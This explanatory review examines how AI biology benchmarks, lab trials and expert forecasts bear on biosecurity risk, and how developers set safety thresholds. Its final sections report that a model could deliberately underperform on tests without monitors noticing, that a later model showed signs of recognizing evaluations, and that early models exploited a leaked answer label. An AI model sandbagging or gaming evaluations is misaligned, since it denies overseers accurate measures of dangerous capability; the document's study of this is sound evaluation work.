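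GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate of eight models, at 27.0%. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 19.0%, and the lowest score was 4.0%. The tasks are harder than the choice in the Active Site trial, which the researchers had made simpler than real cloning. This would explain why 2026 models can answer the trial's question correctly and still fail most of these tasks.

A model with a pass rate of 27% can still understand a lot about cloning. If each protocol had ten decisive steps with independent errors, the model would need to get about 88% of the steps right to reach that score. Many of the failed protocols are mostly correct, which supports this reading.

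GPT-6 Astra failed 365 of 500 attempts. In 246 of those failures, the first error was in the design of primers, short pieces of DNA that mark where copying should start. Often each primer was suitable by itself, but the two in a pair could not work together. In another 92, the protocol ended with something other than a single product. Only five ended with the wrong sequence. The simulator stops at the first error, so the same protocols may contain later errors.

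In a further 15 tasks, the model must decide which DNA constructs an experiment needs. One task required five constructs, including a control to rule out another explanation for the result. Of the 39 sets the models submitted, 38 had the other four constructs right, but none included the control. Several models mentioned the other explanation in their written answers but did not plan to test for it.

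A program that checked only whether the constructs could be built would have passed almost all of these sets. Leaving out the control counted as a failure because the question writers knew the experiment needed it. A laboratory that followed one of these plans would have spent the money and got a clear result, but been unable to interpret it.

Sivakumar and colleagues write that a typical failed answer reads as a complete and well-argued plan, and that only someone who already knows what the experiment requires would see the mistake. They call current systems "convincing enough to mislead" the people most likely to rely on them, those with the least laboratory experience. They base this judgement on reading the answers and did not test it on users. The Active Site notebooks make it more believable, since 27 people there took the wrong components to the bench.

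The scoring may be too harsh in some ways. The models had no chance to ask questions or respond to feedback, and a simulator can't reproduce everything that happens in a laboratory. Some construct-design answers also failed because they left out paperwork that a colleague would have asked for, such as a table of parts to order, even though the biology may have been right.

GPT-6 Astra solved 36 of the 50 protocol tasks (72%) at least once in ten attempts, so choosing well among repeated attempts would help even more here than on BenchBench-Protocol. If every attempt at every task had an independent 27% chance of success, ten attempts would solve about 96% of the tasks. The model instead failed all ten attempts on 14 tasks, which suggests that repeated attempts don't help with some tasks.

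### When the model finds out that it was wrong

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *ABC-Bench*. One of their tests is to write code that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA. Nine biologists with programming experience averaged 20%, with up to five hours each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got perfect scores in all ten of their runs.

The researchers also tried the task on a real robot with harmless DNA from a commercial kit. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a model from 2025, the kit's instructions, photographs of the robot and a list of what was in each container. When the code failed to load, a person sent the model the error message and no other advice. The model consistently fixed the problem in one round, and all three runs produced the right DNA.

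The model did better on the real robot than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that it didn't always check its work in the simulation, though it had the software to do so. On the real robot, a person kept trying to load the code until it worked, so the model could not skip the check.

Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37%. The feedback also covered only mistakes in the code, such as the wrong name for a plastic plate. If the model had calculated the wrong volume of liquid, the code could have loaded without an error and the experiment could still have failed.

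The model also had a tested method from the kit's maker, whereas in BenchBench-Cloning it has to work out the method itself. The two results are compatible because a model can be good at carrying out a known procedure but poor at planning a new one.

Feedback might still improve the planning scores. In BenchBench-Cloning, the simulator evaluates a protocol only after the model has submitted it. If the simulator reported that two primers don't work together, the model could replace them, just as it used error messages to repair the robot code. Software that checks plans this way would help novices more than specialists, because it would catch mistakes that specialists already notice. It would not catch a missing control, because a plan without one still runs.

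The Active Site participants had feedback too, but it was less specific. They could have the DNA they had made sequenced and get the results within a day. The results showed whether it was the right DNA, but not which choice had caused a mistake. A participant who suspected their own technique could have repeated an unworkable plan more carefully.

### Spotting an error and repairing it

It's easier to notice that a protocol is wrong than to fix it. Multiple-choice questions hide this difference because the correct fix is already among the options. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the two skills separately on 2,000 protocols, each with one planted error. A model had to name the type of error, then rewrite the protocol to fix it without damaging the rest. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, which had the highest averages of the models tested without extra tools.

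| Planted error | Named the type correctly | Credit for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value or material | 79.4% | 61.2% |
| Missing step | 78.4% | 38.9% |
| Two steps that contradict each other | 54.4% | 56.2% |
| Vague instruction | 47.4% | 25.3% |

The two columns aren't on quite the same scale, because a partly correct repair earns half the credit. The gap for missing steps is still large. To repair a missing step, the model has to supply the whole instruction rather than correct a wrong value. Vague instructions have the lowest scores on both measures. They may also be the hardest for a novice, who, unlike an experienced scientist, doesn't know roughly what "an appropriate amount" means.

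Li and colleagues also collected 259 real errors from protocols by student teams in iGEM, an international biology competition. Their system, LabCompiler, draws on notes from practice with planted errors, checks each repair against the original protocol, and can revise the repair up to 12 times. On the students' protocols, it correctly identified the type of error 76.8% of the time and received 55.5% of the credit for repairs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model it was built on, scored 43.6% and 39.5% by itself.

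Better checking can therefore make the same model considerably more useful. But every test protocol contained an error, so the results don't show how often the system would try to fix a protocol that was already correct. The researchers also didn't run the repaired protocols in a laboratory to see whether they worked.

If a user notices nine in ten of the errors in the ten-step example but can repair only half of those, the chance of a fully correct protocol is 76%, compared with 95% if they could repair every error they noticed. A user who notices an error but can't repair it can still stop and ask someone before wasting the materials. LabCompiler similarly leaves an ambiguity for a person to settle when the protocol doesn't contain enough evidence. That suits a laboratory with a specialist on hand, but a novice working alone may be no better able to settle the ambiguity than the model was.

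### Which way errors move the estimate

A model's errors usually make benchmark scores overstate how much it helps novices, who often can't tell which answers are wrong. The overstatement should be smaller for specialists, who can correct more of the mistakes, and for anyone whose software checks the protocol automatically.

Trials of older models probably underestimate the uplift from newer ones. If wrong advice about components held people back in 2025 and newer models give the right advice, more people should now reach the bench with a workable plan. How many more would succeed depends on the success rate at the hands-on step, for which the best available estimate is 41%, based on 29 people.

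Whether novices in a trial failed because of bad advice or poor technique matters for estimates of biological risk. A new model can correct the bad advice within months, without the user learning anything, while practical skill changes more slowly. If a low success rate comes mostly from a model's mistakes, it is weak evidence that novices would also fail with the model's successor.

Bad advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. Suppose a novice without a model spends three days finding a published protocol that has an 80% chance of being right for the job. With a model, the novice has a protocol in half a day, but it has only a 60% chance of being right. If the novice starts again after each failure, and each new protocol has the same chance of being right, the expected time is

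expected time = (preparation + experiment) / chance that the protocol is right.

Using the model reduces the expected total time from 10 days to about 9 for a five-day experiment, but increases it from about 16 days to 17.5 for a ten-day experiment. The work takes even longer if the model repeats the same mistake in each new protocol, as GPT-6 Astra apparently did on some of the cloning tasks.

The cloning results from the Active Site trial are consistent with this. Despite their faster start, people with models took 0.4 days longer on average to complete the task, with a 95% interval from 1.5 days faster to 2.3 days slower. The models did save time in cell culture, where they gave participants usable step-by-step instructions.

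## How strongly should a high score count as evidence of danger?

A benchmark score measures whether a model knows the answers to a set of questions. For those answers to cause harm, an attacker has to get them out of the model and be able to act on them. The answers also have to help with a task that currently holds attackers back, and the attacker still needs the intent, the materials and a way past every other barrier. Researchers have measured what models know much better than they have measured these other conditions.

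| Link | Best evidence so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | Benchmarks such as VCT | Topics too hazardous to put in a test |
| A user obtains it | Trials with written questions, tests of refusals | Determined users facing current safeguards |
| The user can act on it | Two laboratory trials with novices | Newer models, and people with training |
| The task is a real bottleneck for an attacker | Historical cases and expert opinion | No direct measurement |
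| Intent, materials and other barriers allow the rest | Historical cases, detected misuse and forecasts | No direct measurement |

What a model appears to know depends on how testers frame the question. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven leading models on choosing specialised biological software. Many scored about 80% when the question named the task, but all seven did worse when they had to work out what was needed from a realistic research scenario. Some models refused many of the scenarios, but those that answered nearly all of them also did noticeably worse. The problems that scientists and attackers actually face are more like the scenarios than the direct questions.

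Refusals also affect whether a user gets an answer, and the *BioTIER* benchmark (2026) measures them. A refusal rate doesn't show which users get answers, though. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study rarely had trouble with safeguards, while a specialist with a harmless aim may have a lot. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Turner, of the University of Virginia, reviews how far biosecurity tests are from estimating real-world risk. Turner asked AI agents to check the review's facts but gave up after nearly every model refused.

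A task is a bottleneck for attackers only if people who could manage everything else fail at it. Help with other tasks does little for someone who is stuck at the bottleneck. Nobody can run an experiment to find out which tasks stop real attackers.

Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, provides some evidence about intent. It describes five cases of worrying biological work with Claude that Anthropic detected and made public. One may have involved a state or military research group. Anthropic banned the accounts. These cases show that some people try to use AI for such work, but not how many. Jetelina notes that Claude's help consisted of faster access to knowledge, which doesn't remove the need for physical work.

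In principle, the chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose a new model raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 75% and nothing else changes. The overall chance then rises by half, which could mean from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000 or from 1 in a million to 1.5 in a million, and the model's scores would be the same in both cases. In practice, the steps also affect each other, since a model that gives better answers may also explain them better, and easier success may tempt more people to try.

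### What a pass and a fail are worth

Probability theory gives a rule for how far a test result should change someone's mind. Let "dangerous" mean that a model would enable noticeably more people to cause serious harm, and let "pass" mean that it reaches a chosen score. Then

odds of danger after the result = odds before × (chance of that result from a dangerous model) / (chance of that result from a harmless model).

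Suppose a dangerous model passes a test 95% of the time and a harmless one passes 70% of the time. Before the test, someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular model is dangerous, which means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, and raises the chance of danger to only about 25%. A fail multiplies them by 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17, and lowers the chance to 4%.

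Counting 100 such models gives the same answer.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Of the 75 models that pass, 19 are dangerous, compared with only one of the 25 that fail. Most harmless models also pass, so a pass is weak evidence of danger. A fail is strong evidence that a model is harmless, because dangerous models almost never fail. Evaluators call this a rule-out test because a low score suggests that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Models with high scores need further study.

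Epoch AI reached the same conclusion about real tests when it reviewed eight AI developers' biological evaluations in June 2025. It considered poor results a good sign that a model adds little risk, but called good results "highly ambiguous". Overall, it found that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, mainly because their results were so uninformative either way.

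A fail is reassuring only if testers have brought out what the model can do. Evaluators call this elicitation, and it includes prompting, tools and repeated attempts. If poor elicitation made dangerous models fail 30% of the time, as often as harmless ones, a fail would leave the 20% estimate unchanged. Refusals can also make a dangerous model fail, even though someone who gets around its safeguards may be able to get the answers.

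Passing several tests of similar skills adds little evidence of danger beyond the first pass, because the results are not independent. A model that does well on VCT will probably do well on another set of virology questions whether or not it is dangerous. Three passes on tests like the one above would raise the estimate from 20% to about 38% if the results were independent among dangerous models and among harmless ones. For tests of similar skills, the increase would be smaller.

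### What happens when every model passes

As models improve, more harmless ones pass, so passing becomes weaker evidence of danger. The table shows how three invented tests would change a starting estimate of 20%.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test above | 95% | 70% | 25% | 4% |
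| A saturated test | 99% | 95% | 21% | 5% |
| A much harder test | 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |

Failing the saturated test would still be reassuring, but only about 4 in 100 models would fail, and a pass by the other 96 would leave the estimate almost unchanged. Passing the harder test is much better evidence of danger, but that test is worse for ruling danger out because half the dangerous models fail it. No single cut-off works well for both detecting danger and ruling it out, so evaluators need easy tests for weak models and hard ones for strong models.

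According to Epoch AI, most of the public tests that developers relied on were saturated by mid-2025, with VCT the main exception. These tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Many of the other evaluations were too secret or too vaguely described to interpret. In one trial, Anthropic set a threshold of five times an internet baseline of 25%. That is 125%, which would be impossible to reach unless the scale went beyond 100%.

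Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, looked for the questions that still tell models apart. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is. In a simple version,

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(ability − difficulty)</sup>).

Suppose an older model has an ability of 1 and a newer one an ability of 2. On an easy question with a difficulty of −2, they would be right 95% and 98% of the time. On a hard question with a difficulty of 1.5, they would be right 38% and 62% of the time. A test full of easy questions would therefore hide most of the improvement.

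Ellison and colleagues found that many questions no longer provide useful information. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks. This is more worrying than a rise in the average score would be, because those tasks are supposed to matter more for real-world risk, but that link is still theoretical.

The starting estimate also matters. If a model passes the test with 95% and 70% pass rates, someone who initially put the chance of danger at 2% would raise it to about 3%, and someone who started at 60% would raise it to about 67%. They could still disagree about the danger even if they agreed about the score. Most of the expert debate is about such starting estimates, because it concerns the parts of the chain that scores don't measure.

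### Is tacit knowledge a real barrier?

Many people who doubt that AI adds much biological risk point to tacit knowledge. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* describes the disagreement as being about which part of making a weapon is hard. AI changes a great deal if the hard part is finding information, but less if it is physical work that depends on feel, judgement and years of practice.

SecureBio argues that the barrier is weakening, based largely on models outscoring virologists on VCT. Cai warns that models could make this rare expertise widely available. Harvard's Belfer Center also argues that models can substitute for knowledge that used to take decades of experience to acquire.

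In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they treat tacit knowledge as a barrier. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their work, Brent and McKelvey break tacit knowledge down into separate abilities, such as choosing between alternatives and solving unexpected problems, and argue that a model could give guidance on each in words.

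Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who had no formal scientific training but learned enough difficult chemistry, largely from the internet, to build a bomb. They consider that work more complex than handling animal viruses in the laboratory. They also questioned three models from 2024 and judged the models' guidance on a virology task accurate.

The bomb-maker's case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn practical skills without a teacher. But one success doesn't show how often people try and fail, and chemistry and virology require different skills. He also learned without AI. If motivated people can already learn such skills with the internet alone, the baseline risk is higher than sceptics think, but the uplift from a model may be smaller. The conversations with models are weaker evidence still, because nobody carried out the advice.

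Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, makes the opposite case from the history of weapons programmes. One Soviet institute designed a weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory. The factory's staff could not produce the weapon until a team from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years. The staff were state-funded professionals with more written guidance than any chatbot user is likely to have.

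Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that tacit knowledge is more than laboratory tips. Some of it belongs to individuals who may not know they have it, some exists only in a team that works together, and some is part of how an organisation runs. On this view, no single person could get all of it from a model. A user without training also couldn't tell good advice from bad.

The Soviet case is good evidence about large programmes. It may be weaker evidence about a small group that wants to make a small amount of a contagious pathogen, because such a group could skip some of the industrial work. The group would still need the laboratory skills, and it would have no expert team to call in.

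The results of Active Site's cloning task partly support both sides. Many people with access to models failed because they used the wrong components, which suggests that they partly lacked information a better model could provide. But they also failed to notice that their plans could not work, which is what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect.

Epoch AI takes a middle position. It points out that only some tacit knowledge is manual skill, and that virology experts don't seem to rate manual skill as far more important than other obstacles. A high score on VCT should therefore worry anyone who was relying on tacit knowledge in general as a barrier, though someone who was relying specifically on manual skill has less reason to change their mind.

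### What the sceptics get right

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that even a large gain in information might leave the chance of an attack low. Information is an early step in the chain leading to an attack, and an attacker would still need equipment, materials and skilled work. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They therefore want researchers to study the whole chain instead of concentrating on what models know about biology.

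They also found the evidence thin. Of the four studies they compared, one reported that models could help students plan an attack, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND's study of 45 people and OpenAI's study of 100 each included such a group, and neither found statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but gave too little detail to interpret it.

The conclusion that models posed no immediate risk is an outdated summary of the evidence. The studies behind it tested models from 2024 or earlier, and small studies can easily miss real effects. Zhang and colleagues have since found large gains on written questions.

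The argument about the chain has held up better. Peppin and colleagues wrote that they knew of no empirical study linking information from a model to later steps in the chain. The Active Site trial then tested one such link, and most of the gain seen in written tests did not appear in laboratory work.

The tests also don't measure access to equipment. Epoch AI notes that well-equipped virology laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention, but it also reports the counterargument that quite a lot of people already have access to one. For them, the risk depends on whether they lack knowledge that a model could supply.

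### Help for novices or for trained people?

Some biosecurity researchers think the focus on novices is a mistake. Trained people can make better use of a model's advice, so they should benefit from a more capable model before novices do. If governments wait until a trial shows that novices succeed, models may already have been helping trained people for years. The concern about trained people has a precedent, since the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was a senior biodefence researcher.

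SecureBio reached a similar conclusion after testing OpenAI models in 2026. The models' strong reasoning made it concerned about "sophisticated planning by expert actors". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience raised a similar concern about governments, which might use AI to build more harmful weapons than they could otherwise make.

The usual reply is that there are far more novices. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, gives numbers for comparing the two arguments. It considers attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people. It estimates that about 150,000 people have doctorates in laboratory biology and about 20 million have bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

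In Righetti's scenario, AI raises the share of the specialists who could make a virus in a laboratory from 20% to 40%, which adds 30,000 people. It raises the share of the graduates from 1% to 11%, which adds 2 million. Righetti assumes that a capable specialist is normally ten times as likely to attempt an attack as a capable graduate, so the 30,000 specialists pose as much of a threat as 300,000 graduates would. The 2 million graduates would therefore account for nearly seven times as much added risk as the specialists, leaving aside how often the authorities would stop each group.

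The result depends almost entirely on the 10-point gain for graduates. If AI raised their success rate by less than 1.5 points, the specialists would matter more than the graduates. Existing trials are too small to tell whether this is the case. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6.5% would require about 3,800 people in each group, roughly 50 times as many as Active Site had.

High benchmark scores are more direct evidence of help to trained people than to untrained people, because trained people can ask the kinds of questions on the test. But even trained people may not know how to get the best results from a model. Lee and colleagues found that adding biological detail to their requests did not reliably improve the models' work with biological software.

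### From ability to yearly risk

Righetti turns a test result into a risk estimate by multiplying six numbers: the number of people of each type, the share who could make a virus, the share the authorities would not stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of people who would then die. The result is the expected number of deaths per year.

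Righetti's calculation starts from a hypothetical trial result instead of a benchmark score. He assumes that a randomised trial found that AI enabled 10% more graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that a panel of experts judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. He estimates that, without new safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would then rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%. Eleven reviewers gave median estimates of 0.1% before the rise and 0.6% after it.

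The uncertainty is much larger than the difference between Righetti and the reviewers. Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and 0.15% to 13% after it. The trial condition was probably not met in mid-2025. Active Site's results on its three core tasks are hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about seven points, and those tasks were simpler than the one in Righetti's scenario.

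In a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how a benchmark result would change their estimates of biological risk. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists on VCT by early 2026.

The survey also asked about safeguards, but in a different scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk in that scenario at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers protected their models against jailbreaks and kept the leading ones off public download sites, and if companies that make DNA to order had to screen customers and orders. The experts thus expected these measures to remove almost 90% of the added risk. The survey did not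 report estimates with safeguards for the VCT scenario, so we can't assume the same reduction from 1.5%. Also, models that anyone can download already outscore virologists on VCT's text questions, and the safeguards on those models are much easier to remove.

The experts' estimate was slightly higher for AI matching virologists on a written test (1.5%) than for a world where half of non-experts can make influenza (1.25%). The difference may be noise, but the estimates should not have been so close, because the second ability would be far more dangerous. Perhaps the experts took a high VCT score by 2026 as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in general and would be much more capable by 2028. The 1.5% would then include the effects of many abilities that VCT doesn't measure.

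Most participants forecast that models would match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched them. The condition for the 1.5% estimate was therefore met well before the deadline.

That doesn't mean the yearly risk is now 1.5%. People who expected the milestone after 2030 may have imagined a much more capable system than o3. When Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters after o3's result, the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the survey's definition also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The participants were different, and some may not have known about o3. Still, a group that treated the VCT result as a fivefold increase in risk should have given a higher number.

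One expert, Moulange, gave an estimate closer to the conditional forecast, putting the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1% to 2%. The figure appears in *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, a summary of Moulange's interview. The summary links it to the survey, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Parry and colleagues' forecasters also disagreed widely. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. After they learned the Active Site results and saw each other's forecasts, the range narrowed and the median fell to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. Some of the new agreement may come from following the group, since the trial provided little information about intent or materials.

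Suppose, using the survey figures, that the yearly risk of an epidemic is 1.5% if a model is dangerous and 0.3% if it is harmless. If the model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the expected risk is 0.54%. In the earlier test example, dangerous models pass 95% of the time and harmless ones 70%, so a pass raises the expected risk only to 0.60%, while a fail lowers it to 0.35%. A developer might still decide that 0.60% justifies expensive safeguards, because an epidemic could kill so many people. But the main reason for them would be the 0.54% risk estimated before the test, since the pass added only 0.06 percentage points.

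In the first survey, forecasters expected models to take years longer than they did to match top virologists on a written test. In the second, they expected models to help novices with laboratory work far more than the models did. Both mistakes make sense if forecasters assumed that written scores and practical success would rise together.

A laboratory result would change the forecasters' estimates of risk, though less than proportionally. If a repeat of the Active Site trial found that 25% of people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without, the median estimate would be 0.7%. If 50% of people with models completed them, it would be 1.3%. The forecasters expect neither result soon. Their median forecast for the completion rate among people with models is 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

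## How do AI developers turn scores into safety decisions?

A developer with a finished model has to decide whether to release it and how to protect it, even when estimates of biological risk are uncertain. The largest developers make this decision under a safety framework, a written policy that sets thresholds for abilities they consider dangerous and lists the safeguards required at each. Staff test the model, judge whether it has reached a threshold, and put the matching safeguards in place.

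### What the thresholds say

The table gives shortened versions of the biology thresholds in three developers' frameworks as they stood in 2025. In Anthropic's labels, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer | Threshold | What the model would have to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm |
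| OpenAI | Critical | Help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without people |
| Anthropic | CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons |
| Anthropic | CBRN-4 | Substantially strengthen a state weapons programme with moderate resources |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1 | Significantly help people with low to medium resources cause harm on a mass scale |

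At OpenAI, a High rating requires safeguards before release. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model family, describes training the model to refuse unsafe requests, running classifiers (automatic filters) that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it, and looking for suspicious patterns across conversations. A Critical rating requires safeguards even while the model is used only inside the company. OpenAI has applied that rule in cybersecurity, where it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, but it rates its leading models only High for biology.

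These thresholds all describe uplift, which a test of a model alone can't measure. Developers therefore choose a score on each benchmark that would make them suspect the model is near the threshold. OpenAI calls this an indicative threshold. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the real one so that it has time to respond.

### When precaution replaced proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had. Anthropic had not established that the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code. OpenAI said in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat the model as High as a precaution, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice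 cause severe harm. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's alert threshold.

These decisions moved the burden of proof from showing that a model is dangerous to ruling danger out. Showing danger would require something like a trial in which novices succeed, and no such trial existed. Under the new standard, a developer applies safeguards once its rule-out tests stop giving low scores, as most had by mid-2025.

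The new rule also made the High rating hard to lose. OpenAI later treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High, and then all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the smallest and cheapest. Yet some laboratory scores were still modest. In 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Codex had scored 43.8% on the company's open-response protocol questions, about level with the median scientist (42%) and well below the scientists' consensus (54%).

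OpenAI also kept GPT-6.2's rating at High in November 2026, although results on the tests for High had slipped slightly, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report (Mowshowitz, 2026). A few points on a troubleshooting test no longer change what OpenAI does, because neither 58% nor 61% would show that the model is harmless. The open question for biology is now whether a model has reached Critical, which the familiar laboratory benchmarks were not built to determine.

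### The tests behind the GPT-6.2 rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) divides its biology tests into those used to assess High, those used to assess Critical, and those included only for information. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which came out 18 days earlier and covers a model for life scientists, lists the usual tests for High, including open-response protocol questions, multiple-response virology questions and TroubleshootingBench.

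OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from protocols that scientists with doctorates had used in their own laboratories. Each question describes a failed result, and the model has to explain it. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 36.4%, the score that separated the top fifth of 12 experts from the rest. With so few experts, the threshold depended on the scores of two or three people.

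Protocol and troubleshooting tests measure usefulness at least as directly as hazard. Scientists need this kind of help when an experiment fails, while someone planning harm needs it only after getting as far as an experiment. OpenAI's product announcement *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* presents a similar test, LabWorkBench, as evidence of usefulness. In LabWorkBench, a model must link changes in real protocols to their results. Troubleshooting takes nearly the same skill, except that the model starts from the bad result and works back to the change.

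The GPT-6.2 card also contains newer, exploratory tests, which Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes at length.

For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet published. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the result will support the hypothesis. Because the results were unpublished, the model can't have memorised them or looked them up.

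This test mainly measures usefulness. A laboratory that can run only three of ten possible experiments would benefit from knowing which are likely to work. The same predictions would save an attacker some failed attempts, but the attacker would still have to run the remaining experiments. The test is also small. If a model predicted 14 of 21 results correctly, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 43% to 85%, and guessing by coin toss would get at least 14 right about 9% of the time.

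In EUREKA-Bench, a model has to devise and program a new method for making biological predictions, such as how stable a protein will be. OpenAI measures the method's accuracy on results the model has not seen and grades its novelty separately. The tasks are ordinary computational biology, so a good score is direct evidence of usefulness to researchers. OpenAI argues that a good score is also relevant to biological risk, because scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that nobody has thought to test for. That is possible, but predicting protein stability is very different from making a weapon, and nobody has measured how closely the two abilities are correlated.

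Sequitur Research gave GPT-6.2 Astra a simulated project that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan genetic work on three harmless organisms, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no help once it had started. This test provides more direct evidence about both usefulness to researchers and biological risk than any question-and-answer test, because an automated laboratory could speed up research and would also remove the need for manual skill. It is also relevant to the part of the Critical threshold about completing the process without people.

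A simulator can only produce the failures its designers thought of, though, and this one assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which few attackers have. OpenAI says it does not yet know what result would be worrying. Without a threshold, it can't determine a rating from the test, but it can use the results as a baseline for later models.

To look for new threats, OpenAI also asked two experts in pandemic science to red-team the model, which means deliberately trying to get harmful help from it. They tested a version without biological safeguards and used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might. They reported that the model "shows weakness" in this area and struggled to combine known ideas into new threats.

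This exercise measures only hazard, and its result is reassuring about the kind of attacker it imitated. It provides less evidence about the expert in OpenAI's definition of Critical, who would ask detailed questions and recognise a promising answer. OpenAI withheld the specific findings because publishing them could be dangerous, so outsiders have to rely on the two experts' judgement.

### Where the cut-offs come from

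OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how hard it is to choose an indicative threshold for Critical. One test asks a model to predict how viruses that infect only bacteria will evolve alongside their hosts. The score measures how surprised the model was by what really happened:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the real outcome).

A lower loss means a better prediction. OpenAI set the threshold at 9.40, using a statistical baseline, internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. GPT-6 Astra scored 13.13, and a version trained not to refuse scored 12.58. If these scores are averages that use natural logarithms, a forecaster at the threshold typically gives the real outcome a probability of about 1 in 12,000, while GPT-6 Astra gives it about 1 in 500,000. The model is therefore far short of the threshold, but the threshold is based partly on expert opinion about a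 task that nobody has linked to real attacks.

OpenAI retired two older tests for Critical after finding faults in them. In one, the model had to work out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and it was not supposed to know that only one was right. Some early versions of the model worked this out from a label in the test software containing the words "single_true". Knowing there was a single answer raised the chance of a correct blind guess from 1 in 31, for all the possible combinations, to 1 in 5. The leak alone could have lifted a model's score to 20%, not far below the 30% threshold.

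GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0% on this test, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. A score of zero is strange because picking one candidate at random each time should give about 20%. The model may have usually picked several candidates or none, in which case the score partly reflects how many candidates it picked rather than its knowledge.

In the other retired test, models designed DNA that a certain kind of protein would bind to, and their designs were compared with those of a free program. OpenAI's threshold was winning 90% of the comparisons, and GPT-6 Astra won 11.27%. A second program scored the designs, so a model could have improved its score by learning that program's mistakes. OpenAI now prefers tests based on real laboratory results.

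Low scores are reassuring only if they reflect the model's full ability. When researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to underperform deliberately, OpenAI found that it could do so without its monitors detecting it. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and worries that it might deliberately underperform on the biology tests. Neither OpenAI nor Mowshowitz reports evidence that it did. A developer that uses low scores to argue that a model is not Critical now has to show that the scores reflect its full ability, a problem that hardly arose when high scores were what mattered. Mowshowitz doubts that GPT-6.2 has reached Critical for biology, though without much confidence.

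### What outside testers found

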